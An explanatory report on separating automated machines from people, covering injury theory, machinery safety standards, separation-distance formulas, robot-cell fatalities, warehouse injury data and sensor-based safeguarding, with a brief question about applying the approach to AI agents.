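# Keeping Autonomous Machines Apart from People: Fences, Railways, Dedicated Lanes, Mines and Their Digital Counterparts

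## What it means to separate machines from people

In machine safety, segregation means keeping automated machines and people apart in space, in time or by permission, so that a machine's error cannot harm anyone. Railways run trains on reserved track, and some mines set aside zones where driverless trucks work and people need clearance to enter. Conventional factory robots, which repeat a fixed set of instructions, mostly work behind safety fencing or far from any worker, according to *Human-Centric Digital Twins in Industry*, a review of factory technology.

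In this report, the boundary is the physical or digital line that separates the machine's area from everything else. A crossing is any place or procedure by which people, goods, data or money pass through that line. An area that nothing entered or left would be very safe for the people outside it but nearly useless to them, so crossings are necessary, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### Space, time and permission

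Separation in space puts distance or a solid obstacle between the machine and the person. A fence is the plainest case.

Separation in time lets machines and people use the same ground at different moments. The machine stops before anyone enters and stays stopped until everyone has left. *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* sorts work with robots into five levels, from a caged robot to simultaneous work on one product. The middle level, "synchronized", is separation in time, with only the person or the robot present at any moment. The hard part is keeping the machine stopped, because a faulty command, a bumped control or the return of power after a cut can restart it. Maintenance crews therefore use lockout, cutting the power and locking it off so that nobody can restore it while a person is inside.

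Separation by permission admits only authorised people, under set conditions. Aviation's example is the restricted area, where aircraft may fly if they meet specified conditions. Segregated airspace is instead separation in space. ICAO's *UTM Framework Edition 2*, guidance on drone traffic from the UN's civil aviation agency, defines it as airspace for the exclusive use of specific users.

A fence is a physical measure, and it works whether or not anyone remembers it. Permission is an operational measure, consisting of rules, lists and habits. A card reader on the gate enforces the list of who may enter, but somebody still has to draw up that list correctly. Separation in time can be operational or physical. Having cleaners come in at night, when the robots are off, is operational, and a supervisor who misreads the rota can undo it. An interlock, which stops the machine or keeps the gate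 shut unless it is safe for a person to enter, makes the same arrangement physical. Real sites combine these measures, for example with a fence whose gate has an interlock and a key that only the maintenance crew holds.

### Injury as energy reaching a body

The theory behind these practices comes from injury research. William Haddon, an American physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, treated injury as a transfer of energy to the body in amounts or at rates it cannot withstand. The energy may be kinetic, thermal, chemical or electrical, or come from ionizing radiation. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker (2009) compare this transfer to infection, in which an agent passes to a host. Just as a doctor can block an infection at several points along its route, a safety engineer can block energy at several points without first deciding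 who was careless.

Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, listed ten ways to intervene, roughly in the order in which an accident unfolds. The first four act on the source of energy, such as a driverless truck. The site can do without the truck, use a lighter or slower one, fit brakes that hold on a slope, or build an escape ramp that gradually slows a runaway. The last four reduce the harm if contact happens, by softening the surfaces people hit, strengthening what might be hit, detecting and limiting the damage quickly, and then repairing and rehabilitating.

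Two entries in the middle of Haddon's list concern separation. One is to separate the energy from the person in space or time. Haddon's examples include sidewalks, the phasing of pedestrian and vehicle traffic, power lines strung out of reach, and the evacuation of the Bikini islanders. He wrote that the hallmark of this strategy is "the elimination of intersections of energy and susceptible structure". The other entry is a material barrier, which Haddon called "very important" and distinguished from separation in space and time, according to his wording as reproduced in *Barrier types*, a guide from the software vendor Wolters Kluwer.

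In Haddon's strict terms, a fence is a barrier, and only an empty strip of ground is separation in space. People usually call both separation, which is mostly harmless, but the two fail in different ways. An empty strip has no parts that can break, but people can wander into it. A barrier takes up little room but has to be strong enough to withstand whatever hits it.

Permission is not listed separately among the ten. A permit only changes who is near the energy, which stays where it was.

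### Where separation ranks among safety measures

Workplace safety has turned this kind of thinking into a ranking. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, puts five kinds of measure in order of preference:

1. elimination of the hazard
2. substitution of something safer
3. engineering controls
4. administrative controls
5. personal protective equipment

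Protective barriers are engineering controls, which rank above administrative controls such as training and rest breaks. Limiting access to hazardous areas is also an administrative control, so a fence is a better form of separation than an entry permit on its own.

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, sets out three steps in order. The designer first makes the machine itself as safe as possible, then adds safeguards such as guards and interlocks for the hazards that remain, and only then relies on information such as warnings, signs and manuals. *Safety of machinery* (Standards Malaysia, 2012), a national adoption identical to the current 2010 edition, is laid out in this order. Design comes first because safety built into the machine is likely to last, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions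 (ISO, 2003). The 2010 edition incorporated that 2003 text without technical change.

Two drafts of the revised EN ISO 12100 have failed, and a third came out in August 2026, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the machinery-safety software firm IBF Solutions. The drafts add material on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity but leave the diagram of the three steps unchanged. The second draft, ISO (2025), requires designers to plan for predictable misuse of a machine but excludes illegal misuse from the assessment, except for cyber threats that could affect safety.

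A fence should outrank a warning because a warning protects a person only if that person notices it, understands it and acts on it every time. Suppose a careful worker walks past an unfenced machine ten times a day, 250 days a year, and keeps to the safe route 999 times in 1,000. That worker will still lapse two or three times a year, and a site with a hundred such workers will have about 250 lapses a year. A fence needs one good decision by whoever installs it, and some maintenance. Runyan and Baker note that passive measures in general, which require nothing of the person they protect, do not rely on knowledge, the will to change or consistent behaviour.

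The evidence mostly supports this ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when they worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Safety training alone was not effective, and the evidence on administrative controls, which include entry permits, was judged insufficient or limited. The searches ended in July 2015, only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the reviewers could not assess publication bias. The engineering category also combines barriers with the outright removal of hazards, so the result supports the ranking in general but does not show how much a fence reduces injuries.

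Separation is still second best, because both rankings put a harmless machine above a fenced one. People who work with fences soon find that their weak point is the need for access. ISO (2025) prescribes a fixed guard, which takes tools to remove, where operators have no reason to enter during normal work. The more often they need access, the greater the risk that somebody removes the guard and does not put it back, so the designer should switch to an interlocked gate or to equipment that detects people. Unreliable guards add to the problem because workers are tempted to bypass them. Where the layout allows, it is better to remove the need to enter, for instance by placing lubrication and adjustment points outside the hazard zone.

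### How much distance a machine needs

Where no solid barrier stands in the way, distance protects people only if the machine can stop within it. Let a machine travel at speed *v*. Between the moment something triggers a stop and the moment the brakes act, a response time *t* passes, and the machine covers *vt* at full speed. If the brakes then slow it at a steady rate *a*, it covers a further *v*²/2*a* before it stands still. The stopping distance is the sum:

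*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the machine travels 5 m before the brakes act and 100/4 = 25 m while braking, so it needs 30 m to stop.

Speed affects the stopping distance far more than response time does in this example. Halving the response time saves 2.5 m, while halving the speed cuts the total to 8.75 m and doubling the speed raises it to 110 m. The formula squares speed because the brakes have to absorb all of the machine's kinetic energy, the energy in Haddon's account, which grows with the square of speed. Braking also varies with the ground and the load. If a wet surface or a downhill stretch cuts *a* to 1 m/s², the same machine at 10 m/s needs 55 m to stop, so a site has to plan for its worst conditions.

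The separation distance is how far away a person must be for the machine to stop before they meet, so it also depends on how far the person moves while the machine is stopping. In the first example, the machine takes 5.5 s to stop, including a half-second delay before braking. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers about 8 m in that time, which brings the separation distance to about 38 m.

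The same 5.5 s matters for gates. If opening a gate only triggers a stop, a person can walk in while the machine is still moving. Designers therefore add a lock that keeps the gate shut until the danger has passed.

### What the strategy offers and what it costs

Segregation is appealing because the machine need not recognise or understand people. A robot behind a good fence can work without sensors that detect humans, and its designers need not predict what a tired technician or a lost visitor will do. The safety case also depends little on the quality of the machine's software. If the boundary holds against the worst that the machine can physically do, a programming error inside it costs money but injures nobody. This makes safety much simpler to establish for a machine whose behaviour is hard to verify.

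Separating machines from people takes land. A machine that can move in any direction and needs 30 m to stop must have a clear circle of about 2,800 square metres around it. At 20 m/s, with a stopping distance of 110 m, the circle grows to about 38,000 square metres. A wall strong enough to stop the machine makes most of that land unnecessary, but walls, gates and interlocks also cost money. NIOSH notes that engineering controls can cost more at the outset than rules or protective equipment but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many workers.

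Separation in time also reduces output, because the machines must stop whenever someone enters their area. The larger the area, the greater the loss. If ten trucks share one zone and a repair inside it takes twenty minutes, the site loses 200 truck-minutes to a single visit. Smaller zones would reduce the loss per visit but require more boundaries and gates.

The least visible drawback of separation is that it rules out work people and machines could do together. This loss is easy to underestimate because it never appears in an accident report or on an invoice for fencing. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* gives the example of fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. Some of the fasteners are much harder to reach than others, so the job suits a mixed team, with people and robots each doing what they do best on the same structure. The paper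 compares three layouts: a conventional one without collaboration, one where fixed sensors keep people and robot apart, and one where the safety zone moves with the robot. In the conventional layout, nobody can work on the hard-to-reach fasteners while the robot does the easy ones.

### The question for software

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, networks or money with little supervision. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what an agent may do.

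Separation looks attractive for AI agents for the same reason it does for factory machines. Nobody would have to prove that the agent behaves well, only that its errors stay contained. Developers already run agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to stop programs from affecting anything outside. There are also proposals for networks reserved for agents and for partly closed agent economies.

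Engineers developed the strategy of separation for heavy moving objects. A software agent has no mass or braking distance, and a leaked file or a fraudulent payment does not transfer energy to anyone's body. Whether the strategy also works for software depends on what would serve as the fence, how often the agent must cross it to be useful, and whether stopping the agent leaves things safe.

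## Fenced cells for industrial robots

An industrial robot cell is the space around one or more robot arms, together with the fences, gates and sensors that keep people out while the arms move. Most of these arms are bolted in place and have a fixed reach, so a fence just beyond that reach can enclose nearly all the danger, and a cell needs far less room than a fast vehicle does. But somebody has to go inside whenever a part jams, a sensor gets dirty or the job changes.

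### A walk through the cell

A person approaching the cell reaches the fence first. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, a NIOSH case report (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986), points out that chains, ropes, rails and painted lines only warn people. Where the hazard is greater, it suggests a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot. If the arm is slower to stop, a lock holds the gate shut until the motion ends.

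Parts also have to move in and out, sometimes every minute, and a gate would slow them down. Many cells therefore have an opening with a light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts that stops the robot when anything breaks a beam. Because parts break the beams too, engineers use muting, which suspends the curtain while a part passes. In Sens2B's *Improving Machine Safety* (2026), the sensor maker Leuze warns that muting often reaches its limits in practice and leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. Leuze sells alternatives, but the weakness is real, since a person who slips in beside a pallet while the curtain is muted won't stop the robot.

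Emergency-stop buttons are within reach of the people working around the cell. They are a backup, since they help only if someone notices the danger and presses one in time.

Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. The worker leaves, shuts the gate, checks that the cell is empty and presses a reset button outside it. Only then can anyone start the robot again. The button must be out of reach from inside the cell, or a worker could reset the system while standing next to the arm. People used to argue over what counted as out of reach, but the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, requires designers to calculate it, as Markus Erdorf of Leuze explains in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025).

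*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a 2015 death in Washington State that illustrates the danger of an automatic restart. A driverless forklift at a water-bottling company had stopped because its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators believe that a worker bent under the raised forks to pull out a piece of plastic. The manufacturer's instructions called for an emergency stop first. Without one, the forklift resumed as soon as its path was clear, and the forks came down on him. The forklift was not in a fenced cell, which has a manual reset to prevent this kind of restart.

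Repairs require more protection than a reset button outside the fence, because opening the gate may not cut the robot's power. Workers therefore use lockout. Each person who goes in locks the power switch off with a personal padlock and keeps the key, so the power stays off until the last person has come out. Workers also have to release or block any remaining energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm.

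Programming is an exception to the separation of people and robots, because a programmer teaching a robot a new path may have to stand close to the tool and watch it move. Cells therefore have a reduced-speed mode, in which the programmer steers the arm from a handheld control and holds an enabling device, a switch that stops the arm when released. The fence doesn't protect the programmer during this work, so safety depends on the low speed, the switch and the programmer's knowledge of where the arm could pin someone. In 1986 Sanderson and colleagues noted that nobody had yet established by experiment what speed was slow enough to be safe.

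### What the 2025 standard requires

ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of ISO's robot standard that deals with complete installations, sets the international rules for cells (ISO, 2025). Its requirements cover the devices described in the walk above, from perimeter guards to muting and reset. They also cover less visible matters, such as preventing people from becoming trapped inside the fence, moving an arm that has no drive power, and deciding which machines an emergency stop must halt. Designers have to protect operators during commissioning, programming, maintenance and repair as well as normal production, and then verify that the safeguards work.

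All of this depends on a workplace that admits only adult workers. The exclusions listed on ISO's summary page include consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 covered the robot system, meaning the robot and the tool on its wrist. The new edition covers the robot application, which also includes the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment. The change is sensible because much of the danger can come from what the robot holds. ISO gives the example of a hot metal bolt, which is harmful despite being small, and a box of paper tissues, which is harmless despite being big. The new edition also includes the rules for robots that share space with people and states how reliable the safety controls must be. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety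 standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says those reliability requirements were previously implied.

The clearer document also has three times as many pages as before, by the count of IDEC, a maker of safety components, and its definitions alone grew from 2 pages to 15. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to the foreword of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025).

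Cybersecurity is new to the ISO standard, which has one clause on it for the cell's design and another for the instruction handbook, both limited to matters that affect safety. Software settings in a modern cell may determine how fast the arm moves and where it has to stop, and the standard also covers remote control and remote servicing. Someone who can change those settings over a network can therefore undo the protection without going near the fence.

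### How far away a light curtain must stand

A fence blocks a person, but a light curtain only detects one. It has to stand far enough from the robot for the arm to stop before a hand arrives. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the separation distance in the notation of the 2024 edition:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*

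*K* is the speed of the approaching person, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the overall response time, which ISO (2024) measures from when the sensor acts to when the risk has been reduced as intended, usually when the machine has stopped. *DDS* is a single term for the distance a hand or arm can reach past the curtain undetected. The designer calculates the reach over, through and under the beams and uses the largest value. *Z* is a margin for factors such as measurement error.

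If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the total stopping time is 0.3 s, the person covers 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 mm while the robot is stopping. Adding 128 mm for reach, the allowance for a curtain that reliably detects objects 30 mm across, gives a distance of 608 mm with no further margin. Strictly, the designer starts with the faster arm speed of 2 m/s, which gives 728 mm. Because that is more than 500 mm, the standard permits the walking speed instead, provided that the result is at least 500 mm.

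Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance between the light curtain and the hazard. As brakes age, the robot takes longer to stop, so a curtain correctly placed at installation can end up too close. This is hard to notice because nobody has moved the curtain. When engineers measure the stopping time, they use the highest of ten readings.

The sensor's resolution matters even more. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, applies the same speed and stopping time to a camera that monitors the space around the robot. A coarse sensor may miss a forearm, so the designer has to allow for a whole outstretched arm.

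| Safeguard | *K* × *T* | Reach | Margin *Z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain, detects 30 mm | 480 mm | 128 mm | 0 mm | 608 mm |
| Camera zone, detects 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm |
| Camera zone, detects 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm |
| Camera zone, detects 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm |

Going from 70 mm to 55 mm saves almost half a metre of floor on every side of the robot, much more than going from 200 mm to 70 mm.

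The 2024 edition also accounts for people reaching under the beams, lowers the bottom beam from 300 mm to 200 mm to stop them crawling in, and allows at most 400 mm between beams. The top beam stays at 900 mm, so the old two-beam barrier no longer complies, as Erdorf notes. The calculation leaves out running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 900 mm in the 0.3 s of the example and arrive before the arm had stopped.

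### Deaths inside the fence

The first known robot death in the United States happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, aged 25, helped run a five-storey storage system in which one-ton robotic carts fetched castings from racks. The system was giving wrong stock readings (or, by another account, was working too slowly), so Williams climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. A cart struck him from behind. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that half an hour passed before anyone found him. Litton, the manufacturer, later argued in court that Ford had let him enter without locking out the machine.

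The death that Sanderson and colleagues investigated in 1984 happened in a similar way. A die-cast operator with 15 years' experience entered a running cell, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The robot pinned him against a steel post that the company had installed to restrain erratic arm movements, and kept pressing. A coworker heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes and went to check. The operator died five days later.

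The investigators thought that his behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had finished the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier and colleagues had warned him. But their description of the cell suggests that its design deserves more emphasis. The perimeter consisted of two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate, and a gap 32 inches (81 cm) wide beside the gate let people enter without opening it. The company afterwards put up a fence that closed the gaps.

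Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, looked for a pattern across many such cases in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a US government register that draws on death certificates, official investigations, news reports and other records. Layne searched its short narratives for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", checked each match by hand and coded the details about the machine and the work under way. The search found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, about three every two years. Of these deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, and 32 happened when a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the person.

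Maintenance came up in 24 of the 41 narratives. Seventeen of those specified the task, which in 12 cases was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are brief, unplanned jobs that a worker expects to finish in a minute, and for which lockout seems most disproportionate. Layne recommends respecting the guarded area, with complete power shutdown and lockout whenever the work is out of the ordinary.

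The share of deaths with maintenance mentioned rose from 42% (8 of 19) in the first thirteen years to 73% (16 of 22) in the last thirteen. The rise may partly reflect fuller narratives, since the share that named even the type of robot went from 53% to 91%. Four more mentions of maintenance in the early narratives would have raised the first figure to 63%. The records therefore don't establish that fences had solved the problem of ordinary operation and left only the problem of repair. Because narratives can omit such details, Layne treats all these shares as minimums.

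The study's keyword search misses any death whose narrative used different words, and Layne believes the total is an undercount. Layne also had no figures for how many people worked near robots or for how long, and so could not calculate a death rate based on exposure. Deaths stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot may have fallen, but that is only a guess without US figures on exposure. The counts also cannot establish that maintenance is more dangerous per hour than production work, though it probably is, because production workers normally stay outside the fence.

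Nonfatal injuries follow a different pattern from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed severe-injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Employers have to report amputations and hospital admissions but not lesser injuries, so finger injuries are probably overrepresented. Even so, a sensor that detects only whole bodies will not protect fingers, and the study calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

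### Why people defeat interlocks

Sanderson and colleagues summarise four deaths in Japan in which people got round the safeguards in different ways. A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted a robot before he was clear of it. In the fourth case, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. Most of these people had seen a fault and wanted to fix it, and none was trying to be reckless.

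The main incentive to bypass an interlock is to save time. Suppose a part jams ten times a shift and takes 20 seconds to free. If stopping, locking out, leaving, resetting and restarting take another four minutes each time, the proper procedure adds 40 minutes of downtime a shift. A worker with a target to meet can avoid nearly all of that by tying down a gate switch, almost always without an accident. Layne did not count bypassed interlocks, so the US death figures can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

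DGUV reports on tests in which people worked alongside a simulated robot in virtual reality. Cautious operators kept well clear of the detection zone, while others looked for the quickest route and accepted breaching the zone if it did not reduce output much. DGUV advises fitting the zone closely to the real hazard, without corners that jut into people's natural path, because needless stops give people a reason to bypass the system. Floor markings combined with a warning area, which alerts people before the robot has to stop, also reduced breaches.

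A robot that jams less often gives workers less reason to enter its fenced cell, and if a large cell is divided into sections, opening one gate doesn't have to stop the whole cell. Designers can also make the safeguards harder to bypass, for example by using a gate switch that responds only to its own coded key and not to any magnet. That helps, but a worker who loses 40 minutes a shift will keep looking for another way to bypass them.

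Sanderson and colleagues mention a trend in parts of Europe in the early 1980s towards less guarding, on the theory that fences create a false sense of security and that exposed workers develop self-discipline. The 1984 accident gives little support to this theory, since the victim was experienced, recently trained and well aware of the rule, but went in anyway.

### When robots bring the work to the fence

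Some warehouses put a whole floor behind a fence. In the Amazon warehouse that Fortune (2019) described, robots carried six-foot shelves behind a chain-link fence. The reporter Will Evans explains in Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) that the robots bring the shelves to workers at stations, who pick out the products. The pickers hardly ever enter the fenced area, even though goods leave it constantly. When a toy falls on the floor or the robots get into a traffic jam, a specialist goes in wearing a belt that halts the nearest robots and makes the others slow down or change course. This way, the warehouse doesn't have to shut down completely every time an item is dropped.

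The arrangement seems to protect workers from collisions and heavy work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, used injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that required days off work, but 77% more non-severe injuries. Fences can explain only part of the drop in severe injuries, because robots also spare workers long walks and heavy lifting.

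However, an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found higher injury rates at Amazon warehouses with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% higher than the rate at other sites. Amazon responds that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022.

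The findings conflict partly because the sources define serious injuries differently. In a document from the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour matters, they are injuries that force a worker either to miss work or to switch to modified duty. Burtch and colleagues class an injury, such as a strained shoulder, as non-severe if it leads only to lighter duties. Amazon's figure for lost time fits their result fairly well, but its figure for all recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with it. A 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would lower the total only if severe injuries had initially made up about two-thirds of it. However, Amazon's figures cover a later year and simply compare sites, which may differ in other ways.

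The most likely reason for the extra minor injuries is the faster pace of work. In online posts the researchers studied, workers described robotic sites as less exhausting than older ones but more repetitive, with required picking rates two to three times higher in some cases, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Sprains and strains also rose relative to cuts, fractures and bruises in peak periods such as Prime Day, and they did so more at robotic sites than at conventional ones. Collisions with robots would have produced more fractures and bruises. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to faster work, but their evidence is observational, and Amazon did not choose at random which buildings got robots.

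Robots therefore appear to contribute to injuries outside the fence, even without a malfunction. In Haddon's terms, the energy that strains a picker's shoulder comes from the picker's own movements, repeated too often and too fast, so a barrier against a moving machine does not stop it. The robots make a higher work rate possible, and management decides whether to demand it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes how warehouses use algorithms to generate productivity rates and track the pace of work in real time.

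Greenwood and colleagues recommend realistic targets, task rotation and better job design. Targets and rotation are administrative measures, so they depend on managers keeping to them in the busiest weeks of the year. A station could instead be built to send the next shelf only when the picker calls for it. This would give the picker some control over the pace, but it would help only if the quota left the picker free to wait.

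## Robots without fences: separation kept by sensors

A robot cell can protect people without a fence by using laser scanners, light curtains or safety functions built into the robot, as Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). Nelson Shea chairs the ISO group behind the robot standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms meant for unfenced work.

*Working Safely with Robot Workers*, a 2016 NIOSH paper by Murashov, Hearl and Howard, traces sensor-based separation to 2007, when Pilz launched a multi-camera system that slows a robot as a worker approaches and stops it if the worker gets too close. By 2012 BMW had a slow-moving robot in South Carolina that glued down door insulation while a worker held the material in place. The paper concludes that isolation "is no longer an option" once people and robots work side by side. This is true of fences, but two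 of the three main methods still keep people away from a moving robot.

### Three ways to do without a fence

The simplest method is to stop the robot whenever a person enters its area. A sensor monitors the floor, and when it detects someone, the arm halts and a safety function checks that it stays still. The motors can remain powered, so work resumes quickly. ISO (2016) called this a safety-rated monitored stop in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The person and the robot use the same space at different times, with a sensor in place of the gate. If the robot restarts automatically once the area is clear, the sensor must also detect anyone still inside. In a fenced cell, the worker who presses the reset button makes that check.

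Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot keep working while people are nearby. NIST, the US measurement and standards institute, describes it as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance. The robot runs fast when people are far away, slows as they approach and stops before they can touch it. The boundary is an invisible line around the moving parts that travels with the arm and shrinks as it slows.

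Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person, but the designer keeps the force and pressure of that contact too low to injure them. In Haddon's terms, this reduces the energy at its source instead of separating it from people.

ISO/TS 15066 also covered hand guiding, in which a person steers the arm by holding it. This is more like using a power tool than working near an autonomous machine.

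ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) now includes most of ISO/TS 15066. The standard avoids the common trade term "collaborative robot", often shortened to "cobot", because only a whole application, including the tool and workpiece, can be collaborative.

### The distance a moving robot needs

A light curtain stands at a fixed distance from the hazard, which the designer calculates once. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot's controls have to know at every moment how close a person may come. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, a study of camera-based robot safety, give the formula for this minimum distance:

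*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

- *S*h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot stops.
- *S*r is the distance the robot covers while the system reacts, before it begins to brake.
- *S*s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
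- *Z*d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Z*r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

If the system cannot measure how fast a person is moving, it assumes the speeds used for light curtains, which are 1.6 m/s at distances over half a metre and 2.0 m/s at shorter distances.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 s to stop. In those 0.4 s, the person covers 0.64 m, while the robot covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.15 m during it. Reach and measurement error add another 0.3 m, so the required separation is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 m.

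The table changes one condition at a time. The robot is assumed to brake at the same rate at every speed, so a slower robot takes less time and distance to stop.

| Case | *S*h | *S*r | *S*s | *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r | *S*p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m |
| Robot at 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 2.22 m |
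| Allowance for reach and error doubled | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Reaction takes 0.3 s | 0.96 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 1.71 m |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the required separation by 40 cm, and more than half of that comes from the person having less time to walk. Slowing down further helps less and less. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.46 m of separation, made up of the person's movement during the reaction time plus the allowance for reach and error.

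Every extra tenth of a second a sensor takes to respond adds 0.26 m to the required separation distance, compared with 0.16 m for a light curtain, because the robot is also moving toward the person. This matters for camera systems that use neural networks to find people, since the network needs time to process each image.

### What a moving boundary depends on

Unlike a fence, which doesn't need to detect people, a sensor-based boundary exists only while the sensor works. The designer therefore has to show that the sensor detects people reliably and quickly, even in the worst case.

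Bricher and Müller used a light bulb to measure the delay between an event in a camera's view and the robot slowing to a safe speed. The robot's controller flashed the bulb, and the vision system registered the flash and searched the image for a person before the robot slowed. They ran this test for 300 seconds with each algorithm. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

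Measuring the delay for five minutes is enough for a feasibility study, which is how Bricher and Müller describe their work, but far too little for a safety case. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default reliability for a protective stop, the kind a sensor triggers, is performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A five-minute measurement may miss the rare case in which a processor stalls or a message arrives late.

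Cameras also make errors that a fence cannot. The depth camera in the experiment sometimes reported objects almost touching the lens when nothing was there, so the software ignored all readings below a set distance. That rule would also discard readings from a real hand close to the lens. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs a company that makes humanoid robots, warns that a system that is clever on average may not be safe in the worst case. A vision system may find people in 99.9% of images, but if the 0.1% it misses all show someone crouching behind a pallet, it does not protect that person.

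The designer must also know how long the robot takes to stop. An outstretched arm with a heavy part usually takes longer than a folded, empty one, so a boundary based on the folded, empty arm is too close to the robot. ISO (2025), in the part of the standard for robot makers, includes functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, but someone still has to check the result on the real installation. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a test that uses a high-speed camera to check whether an arm with laser sensors keeps its distance. The protocol covers only indoor factories and warehouses, and the user must complete a risk assessment first.

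Finally, stopping has to leave the robot in a safe state. A bolted-down arm with good brakes and an empty gripper is usually safe once it stops. But an arm that stops with a person pinned under it keeps pressing, so the standard has a section on moving a robot without drive power. A gripper that opens when it loses power may drop its load on someone's foot. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define an approved exit state for each autonomous robot, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers the right response. Fenced cells need this planning too, but people are usually out of the way when a robot there stops in an unsafe state.

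### When contact is allowed

Force limiting removes much of this dependence on detecting people at a distance, because a missed detection matters less if every possible contact is mild. The difficulty is showing that every possible contact is mild.

IBF Solutions distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away, such as an upper arm. In quasi-static contact, it clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table. Clamping is more dangerous because the person cannot escape and the force may continue. The risk therefore depends as much on the layout of the workplace as on the robot arm. A post, wall or fixture can turn a harmless push into a crushing injury, as the steel post did in the 1984 death described earlier.

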